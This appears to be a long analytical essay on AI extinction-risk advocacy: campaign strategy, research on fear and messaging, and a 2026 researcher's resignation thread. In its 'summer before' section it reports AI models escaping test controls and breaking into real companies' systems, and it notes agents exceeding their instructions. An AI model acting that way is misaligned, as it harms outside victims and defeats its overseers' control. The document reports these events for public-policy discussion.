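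Soares agrees that "even if the chance is tiny" is a bad argument, and thinks advocates who fall back on it do damage. He tells people that he isn't talking about a tiny risk. For anyone who believes in a 10 percent chance within a decade, the risk is plainly not tiny, since a healthy forty-year-old in Britain has only about a 2 percent chance of dying from everything else in that time.

Even the sceptical forecasters' figure is not very small. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly, and Dutch engineers designed some of their sea defences for a storm expected once in 10,000 years. But the Dutch could estimate their risk from tide records, and forecasters have no comparable records for AI. Suspicious listeners have more reason to question the source of the AI figure than its size, and stating the risk more plainly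 does not answer that objection.

### Belief before bills

Campaigners for a pause generally leave legislators to draft the laws. They see their own job as showing what the public wants those laws to achieve. They also expect public concern to make smaller requests easier to win, because companies and politicians would have more to lose by refusing.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, applies the argument to officials. Its author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 contained the word "cyber" and one contained "takeover". (A reader pointed out that about 7 percent raised loss of control in some form. The author accepted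 this, but found that fewer than 1 percent described anything existential.)

The American figures are more encouraging. Forty members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and that number had doubled roughly every five and a half months. If it kept doubling at that rate, half of Congress would have done so 15 months later. But the author counted only about three members willing to push for safety even if it hurt them, and a treaty like MIRI's would need many more like them.

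The essay uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if companies carry on roughly as they are, and 7 percent under a strong international agreement. He later raised the second figure to 19 percent, which means the agreement would cut the risk by 58 percent rather than 84 percent. These estimates are personal judgements of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and the revision shows how much they can change within months.

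Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, has answered the objection that a serious accident would persuade officials faster than any campaign. She argues that an alarming event changes minds only if people already believe such an event would show AI to be dangerous, they recognise it quickly when it comes, and it points to an obvious next action. The essay's author saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos fail to change minds in this way. Its hacking ability got ministers' advisers talking about cybersecurity, but the conversation stopped there, and many of them asked whether it was just hype.

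People who come to believe in the risk can also act in ways the advocate didn't want. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that raising awareness without a concrete proposal can contribute to a race to build AI. The standard example is OpenAI, which some of its founders started because they feared what others would build. The state laws in California and New York passed with little talk of extinction, but they don't count against the agenda argument, which is about measures large enough to stop a superintelligence. No legislature has passed such a measure, so the evidence has to come from the smaller things warnings have achieved.

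### What followed the 2023 statements

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter. They thought parts of the letter were alarmist but shared its main concern, and they called for a world summit on AI. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that he would host one. That October he quoted the extinction statement in a speech and announced an AI safety institute. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries including China and the United States signed a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm, and the United States announced its own institute. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which is close to what California law now requires.

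The statements deserve only part of the credit. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would have brought AI to ministers' attention anyway. Before the extinction statement, Britain had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. But he quoted the statement, so it at least gave him an authority to cite for a worry that politicians had until then treated as science fiction.

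The momentum did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments talked mostly about investment, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration. Britain soon renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The institute survived, though, and in 2026 it gave ministers facts to act on. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to the institute's measurements. A very broad warning that asked for almost nothing had helped to create a body that produces checkable claims, but it had not led to anything close to a halt.

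### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tested the agenda argument more directly. Since late 2024 its staff have briefed legislators on extinction risk and asked each to sign a public statement. They began with cold emails and no contacts in Parliament. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* reports an early count of 20 signatories from 60 meetings.

García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first staffers and MPs to see the statement all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange.

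*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, gives the fullest later count. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the politicians who took a meeting and didn't already support the campaign later signed. People who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more interested than those who don't, so the rate for legislators in general would be lower. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the British total as "over 125" that summer, along with more than 30 Canadian legislators.

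Zero Hour, a climate campaign, signed up British parliamentarians at about half ControlAI's pace, although its cause was far better known. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 in sixteen months. The comparison comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose this.

The signatures committed people to less than the campaign's reputation suggests. The statement has three parts:

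- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- Britain should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

A signatory therefore reports other people's warning about extinction, in words taken from the 2023 statement, and endorses a milder warning about security. The promise in the third part comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign while only asking the party to keep it.

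ControlAI asked for more once it had that support. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the group, to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to the prime minister asking him to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, and bills of this kind very rarely become law without its help. The first debate in the House of Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI was due on 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

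ControlAI's approach looks a lot like Weick's series of small wins. It stated the worst risk from the start, but it got from a cold email to a proposed ban by asking for a little more each time. Broad warnings and small steps worked together here, at least in winning over backbenchers.

Ministers, though, held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count. Ministers began to act in the summer of 2026, but Narayan's statement cited incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, and it came months after most of the signatures. The campaign may have prepared Parliament to take those incidents seriously, as one would expect from Elmore's argument, but nobody can tell how Parliament would have reacted without the campaign.

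Supporters do not all want the same thing. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign in the House of Lords. She wanted superintelligence recognised as a security threat, with guardrails, but she also wanted "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Ngo worries about this kind of response, in which a government hears that a technology is very powerful and decides to acquire it.

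### What informed sceptics teach

Half the politicians in a sample can be wrong, so their signatures are weak evidence that a warning is true. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks blunt campaigning makes it harder to find out whether a warning is true. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he explains that he spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff to adopt precautions that require few resources. They know the subject well and notice when he is bluffing. If one of his arguments is weak, they tell him, and he often changes his mind. He can also see whether people do what he asked.

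People campaigning for radical change mostly talk to politicians and the public, who know much less and whose attention is hard to get. That audience rewards confidence and rarely catches a technical mistake. Shlegeris thinks this has a large effect and has made many radical campaigners sloppy. He doesn't conclude that moderates are right about strategy, and he thinks working inside an AI company distorts judgement in its own way.

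Yudkowsky replied that moderates face a worse pressure, to believe whatever sounds reasonable to their friends. He pointed to work from around 2021, associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, that put the arrival of human-level AI at about 2050 and the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent. He also came closer than Christiano in the Olympiad wager, which is a small point in his favour. But another participant noted that someone can hold extreme beliefs and still use moderate methods. Yudkowsky's examples are about beliefs, so they don't bear directly on Shlegeris's recommendation about which audience to address.

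García Martínez disputes that campaigners learn nothing from politicians, and says politicians' questions kept her colleagues thinking for months. That is believable for policy questions but less so for technical ones, since many of the parliamentarians she met were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI to resist being shut down. A campaigner who wants to persuade both politicians and experts could put each new claim to a hostile expert before taking it to Parliament.

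### Radical demands and radical tactics

The *Overton window* is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. According to the theory, if prominent people demand a worldwide halt to AI development, a licensing law starts to look like the middle option. The *radical flank effect* is the change that a movement's radical wing causes in support for its moderate wing. Radicals might increase that support by making the moderates look sensible, or reduce it by discrediting the whole movement.

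*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group in the same movement, whose agenda and tactics varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

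The experiments weaken the window argument as AI advocates usually make it, but they don't refute it. A book that calls for a treaty, or a briefing that ends with a proposed ban, combines a radical demand with orderly tactics, and the experiments found no benefit from radical demands. However, they measured support for groups rather than for laws, and some of the people making radical demands about AI are Nobel laureates, which may matter.

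Evidence from AI politics is thinner. The friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047 admitted the endorsements for his book were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. But another participant in that discussion thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look mild, but SB 1047 was hardly an extreme demand.

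### Violence and party politics

AI campaigners have good reason to reject the tactics that helped moderates in those experiments. Some people fear that alarm will lead to such tactics anyway, because a person who believes a company is about to kill everyone may come to see an attack on its staff as self-defence. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat it linked to a former member of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police.

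Most people who are alarmed about AI respond peacefully. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000, and its British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. PauseAI requires its protesters to be peaceful, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to enforce a ban by force if necessary, rejects violence by individuals. A warning that gives people a lawful way to act is probably less likely to lead to violence than one that leaves them frightened with nothing to do.

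Partisan division is a more ordinary danger and may be a greater one. Campaigners for a pause have imagined Donald Trump adopting their slogan and his opponents then rejecting it. So far the coalition is broad. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of a trade union institute, a teachers' union, Progressive Democrats of America, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI. García Martínez found that whether a British politician had a background in computing affected a briefing more than their party did.

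It is not yet clear whether AI risk will stay out of party politics in the United States. Pinsent Masons reported in September that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator on the left, was expected to introduce a ban on superintelligence, and thought it unlikely to get far in a Republican Congress. If the best-known bill comes from one side, broad support among churches and unions may not be enough to keep the issue from becoming partisan.

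### If there are only a few years left

The time argument is strongest against people who want to build up gradually. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a British climate law, among the most successful in recent memory, took three and a half years from launch to enactment, even though the public already accepted the problem. Passing a reporting law, then an audit law, then a licensing law could easily take a decade.

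But large measures are slow too. Suppose that gradual steps have a 60 percent chance of producing adequate protection, but take eight years. Suppose that an open campaign for a ban has only a 10 percent chance but would succeed within three years. (The numbers are invented.)

| When the danger arrives | Chance that gradual steps protect people | Chance that the campaign for a ban does |
|---|---|---|
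| Within 3 years | 0% | 0% |
| In 3 to 8 years | 0% | 10% |
| After 8 years | 60% | 10% |

The campaign for a ban is the better choice only if the danger is more than five times as likely to arrive in three to eight years as later. Someone as sure as Yudkowsky that superintelligence is near may well believe that, but someone who expects it in the 2040s should not. Both groups could also pursue the two strategies at once, unless one makes the other less likely to succeed.

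None of the measures in the table would help if the danger arrives within three years. Officials could act fast enough only by using powers they already have, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models. Some of them would have to be worried enough to do so, but it is easier to worry a few dozen officials in three years than to negotiate a treaty.

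## How audiences respond to extinction warnings and to concrete harms

Health campaigns have tried for decades to frighten people into giving up cigarettes or wearing seat belts, so psychologists know a fair amount about when fear changes behaviour. There is much less research on AI warnings, and nearly all of it dates from 2024 or later.

### Fear with and without a remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to a frightening message. They first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they stop paying attention. Otherwise, they consider whether they can do anything about it. *Efficacy* is their belief that a response would work and that they can carry it out.

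A smoker who fears lung cancer and thinks they can quit will try to quit, a response Witte called danger control. A smoker who is just as frightened but has failed to quit five times is more likely to try to reduce the fear, by avoiding the subject, deciding that doctors exaggerate, or getting annoyed with whoever brought it up. Witte called this fear control, and in her model a scarier message makes it worse.

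A warning that AI may kill everyone, with no suggested action, combines a very high threat with almost no efficacy. The model predicts that people who don't believe the warning will ignore it, and that many who do will look for reasons to stop believing it.

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in 2015 by pooling 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, a frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 in 100 people who received the message would score above the comparison group's average, instead of 50. Messages that told people what to do had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired.

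Witte's model suggests that a bare warning will do nothing or do harm, while the pooled studies suggest that it will do some good, though much less than it could. The pooled studies are the better guide, but most of them concerned health, where one person can do most of what is needed. Nobody can stop superintelligence alone, so the effect of a bare warning about AI is probably even smaller than 0.21. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better when the message recommended a single action rather than a lasting habit. That favours requests such as "write to your MP before Thursday's vote".

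Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than smoking is, because one person's effort makes almost no difference. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Some interventions tried to convince participants that their actions mattered, and others stressed that the problem was relevant to them or to people around them. Stressing relevance to people around them worked best at getting participants to share news articles. Offering a remedy may therefore not be enough if the audience doesn't see how the problem relates to anyone they know.

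### Concern, priority, support and action

Someone can tell a pollster that AI worries them, rank it below rent and hospitals, support a law to regulate it, and never act on the issue. Concern, priority, support for a policy and action are different outcomes, and people who argue about messaging often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

In June 2026, 52 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021 (TechSpot, 2026).

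Until recently, the public gave AI low priority. In a five-country survey in June 2025, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, according to GZERO Media (2026), AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry in a poll by the research firm Public First in at least 15 countries. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so their results can't be compared directly, but advocates can no longer assume that voters regard AI as a minor issue.

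Most people also support more regulation. In the 2025 survey, those who wanted more rules outnumbered those satisfied with the existing rules by three to one. But very few of them act on that view, at least over the risk of extinction. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings think the warnings distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British.

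Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

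Extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect, but the result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. By a calculation from the published p-value, that experiment would be hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points.

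In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. They already believed in present harms, and a few headlines didn't change that belief.

The experiments show only how concerned people were right after a single reading. Participants could give every risk a nine, so the rating scales didn't force them to make trade-offs. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition and about support for AI policies, but their main results don't cover either. The distraction argument is also often about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

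*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers that institutional version and finds too little argument for it. One form of it holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk, and more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from addressing present harms. The institutional claim is unproven but could still be true, since a regulator with twelve staff, for example, does have to choose what to work on.

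### Which message would people act on?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should stop leading with warnings of extinction. They are advising their own side, since they want catastrophic risks regulated and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to build public engagement with AI risk.

Their new evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition, so each person saw each message about three times.

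Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. (The abstract says it was lowest across all demographics, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.)

Forced choice is a good way to rank messages because respondents can't call everything important, but it can't show whether any of the messages would move someone to act. One theme would rank first and another last even if all 18 messages were highly persuasive or all 18 were useless. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also sharply lower a theme's average. The mental health theme scored much lower because of a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst almost equally often.

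Jobs were the winning theme, but people in focus groups rarely connected their worries about their jobs to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

The rest of Trippenbach and colleagues' case against extinction messages is weaker and relies on other people's research. They suggest three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they are inferring all this from research on other topics and have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

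The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their existing view of the world. In 2022, 21 laboratories reported that they had repeated one of the theory's standard experiments and found no effect. The claim about personal experience is also doubtful, because people can evidently worry about things that have not happened to them. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI*, found that 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4 percent were more worried about themselves than about society.

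*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward example because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings could work better once people have seen AI do something frightening. By late 2026, people had more such events to draw on than respondents did in October 2025.

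A randomised trial from 2026 had a similar result to the message test. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Social Change Lab assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On a scale that gives the most effective topic 100, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of any harm. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act, or that the extinction text had a seventh as much effect on behaviour as the environmental one.

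Social Change Lab planned to measure real actions as well as intentions. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Manifund), describes eight conditions and outcomes such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is impressive for an online study, but the overall total doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

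The British and American results differ on which concrete harm works best. Messages about jobs did best in the United States but were middling in Britain, where the trial had no separate category for children. Extinction messages ranked at the bottom in both countries, and I would not expect better messages to reverse that for a general audience.

### An hour at Harvard

A headline or one-line message gives people very little information. In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard the argument for AI extinction risk discussed for an hour. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought before and after the event.

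Respondents estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. They chose from seven ranges, with 40 to 60 percent counted as 50 and the next range up counted as 70, so the smallest possible rise in the median was 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and six gave a lower one.

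People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion, but people hearing a persuasive case for the first time would likely change their estimates more than people who had already heard it.

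The audience was friendly: its median answer before the talk was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel they ought to have been persuaded.

The event still provides slight evidence against the idea that people recoil from talk of extinction. Most attendees did not recoil, but people who do would presumably have stayed at home.

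Kestin and Soares also asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, a net gain of two people, but nobody had to rank the risk against other priorities.

| Study | Outcome measured | Result for extinction messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern | Belief that AI could cause catastrophe rose slightly |
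| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message people say would make them act | Last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab's trial | Willingness to act | Lowest score of any harm |
| Kestin and Soares | Concern, and agreement that the risk is a priority | Mean estimate rose by 6 points |

These results are compatible because an extinction warning can raise people's estimate of the danger without doing much to make them act, as Witte's model would roughly predict. Support for particular policies is the biggest gap, and a legislator would probably care about it most.

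### Did concern about losing control fall by half?

Advocates of concrete messages sometimes say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while extinction warnings became more common. They attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries.

The press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) gives no trend in concern about loss of control, so it does not support the claim of a two-year fall. The only 67 percent figure in the release is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. The survey took place in June 2025, so showing a two-year fall would require an earlier figure from another survey. The comparison would be fair only if both surveys had asked similar people the same question.

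Four months after the report came out, Seismic researchers, including Trippenbach, gave a quite different account. They wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 percent, and cited the same Seismic survey among their sources. Advocates should stop using the figure unless someone produces the two original questions.

Small differences in wording or counting could easily produce a fall of that size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 percent of Americans were concerned about this in the summer of 2025, including 27 percent who were only "somewhat concerned". Leaving them out lowers the total by 27 points, to 58 percent. The choice of countries also matters. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* notes that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain and the United States.

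Asking the same question repeatedly is a better way to measure a trend. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people, without mentioning AI, to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In its latest American survey, 34 percent named AI or something similar. According to Gallup, Americans' broader attitudes towards AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years.

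### Leading with jobs and children

Both sides of the messaging debate can accept that most people find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction. They disagree about what happens after people are persuaded.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents the case for starting with everyday harms. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that the AI safety movement needs to ally with large groups of voters to match the industry's money and influence. He attributes lost jobs, surveillance and data centres to the same problem that worries people who fear extinction, which is that a few unaccountable companies are seeking enormous power. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and is mainly worried about extinction, thinks advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

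Many people worry about concrete harms from AI. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state. Swedes expected AI to worsen unemployment and disinformation more than almost anything else, according to Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026).

Trippenbach and colleagues explain how public concern about concrete harms might lead to safeguards against extinction. Public anger over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots could produce laws on testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Once a regulator has staff who can test a chatbot for its effects on children, it can ask them to test for other dangers. Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. Public concern about children's safety, including concern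 over the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, helped bring about the Act, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, replies that such a movement would stop addressing the largest risk. Popular measures, such as a ban on new data centres, are not necessarily good policy. He also thinks the AI risk movement's best asset is the credibility of its experts, which a badly run popular campaign could waste. Transformer answers that extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so it may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all.

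In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and SB 53, a separate bill on catastrophic risk with its own sponsors. SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. These protections are worthwhile, but a company could comply with all of them while training a model of any size. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns about everyday harms could stall at measures such as parental controls, and say that campaigners would have to deliberately link them to wider reforms.

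Social Change Lab observed in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that local campaigns against particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition, had won bans in some cities but had not grown into a movement about larger risks.

Data centres show how much power a local grievance can have. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a project, while PauseAI's 300 marchers stopped nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing takes a minute and marching takes a day. The neighbours also had a council with the authority to refuse, a date on which it would decide, and a good chance of winning. Their advantage may have had as much to do with efficacy as with the subject. (The developer can also build somewhere else, in which case the world has as much computing power as before.)

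ControlAI's success with an extinction message supports that reading, because the politicians it met had more power than an ordinary voter and a specific statement to sign. An experiment could separate the two explanations by warning people about either extinction or jobs, with or without an achievable request. If the request matters more than the subject, campaigners could keep the extinction message and follow it with an achievable request.

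Sherman seems to have reached a similar view. He told Transformer that the task was less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". Alarmed people who see no lawful way to make a difference may become apathetic, and some may turn violent. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly written about existential risk from AI. One case proves very little, but it is consistent with that concern.

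An advocate can lead with jobs and still be as candid as Soares asks, as long as they go on to say what else worries them. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction would do little to reduce concern about jobs.

Before campaigning for the resulting law, advocates can check whether it would help with the larger danger by asking whether its duties would apply to a powerful model that a company uses only internally. SB 53's duties do to some extent, but those of a law about companion chatbots do not.

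## The September 2026 extinction warning and what followed

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X in seven posts. The first post accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and drew more than 100 million views within about a day. No earlier resignation over AI safety had come close to that number, and the largest experiments on extinction messages had involved about ten thousand people, so this is the largest test so far of what a broad warning can do. The warning's effects are hard to isolate because AI models had already broken into real companies' computers that summer.

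### The summer before

During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the announcements came about a week apart and that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

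Anthropic at first described its incidents more as operational failures than as alignment failures. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, notes that the company changed its emphasis in September, after finding a fourth incident. It now said that faulty test set-ups had made the incidents possible, but that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led to them.

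Two open letters followed the break-ins. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In August OpenAI released a letter, signed by more than 100 organisations, calling for collective action on cyberdefence. Both letters responded to specific incidents with an outside victim, and the employees addressed their request to a named actor, so the summer had gone well for advocates of checkable claims before Coxon posted anything.

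### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His thread made several different kinds of claim:

- Neither company was acting responsibly, and both were racing towards AI that improves itself.
- AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.
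- Those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and many executives tone this down in the press.
- Anthropic understood the stakes but was locked in the race, because its leaders believed that nobody else would act responsibly.
- A private company should not be the one to start the endgame.
- The remedy might require costly measures, "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

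Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's criticism was more careful than the headlines. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on the people doing it, but he did not call it fake.

His evidence was his own testimony. It is very weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, but good evidence of what his colleagues believed, because he was in a position to know. The third claim is also partly checkable, since his colleagues could confirm or deny it.

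### Colleagues confirm it

The first confirmation came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the times encoded in the posts' identification numbers on X. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

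Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said the moment called for extreme caution, and two of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the laboratories should slow down. Anthropic described its safeguards as strong in an official statement to CBS News.

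These replies establish that some senior people sincerely hold the belief, but not how common it is. They add almost no evidence on whether it is true, since Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement.

Hubinger also agreed to a slightly different deadline from Coxon's. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which means by about 2030, while Hubinger said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10 percent chance over ten years would come to roughly 4 percent by the end of 2030. The blogger paddo (2026) soon confused the two deadlines. *I Agree With Jacob* quotes Hubinger correctly in the body, but its opening summary has him putting extinction at over 10 percent "this decade". Such slips matter to anyone who has to defend the forecast later, because critics in January 2031 will remember the shorter deadline.

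### Why this one spread

Safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with one from May 2024 in which Jan Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had taken "a backseat to shiny products." Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in two days. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts.

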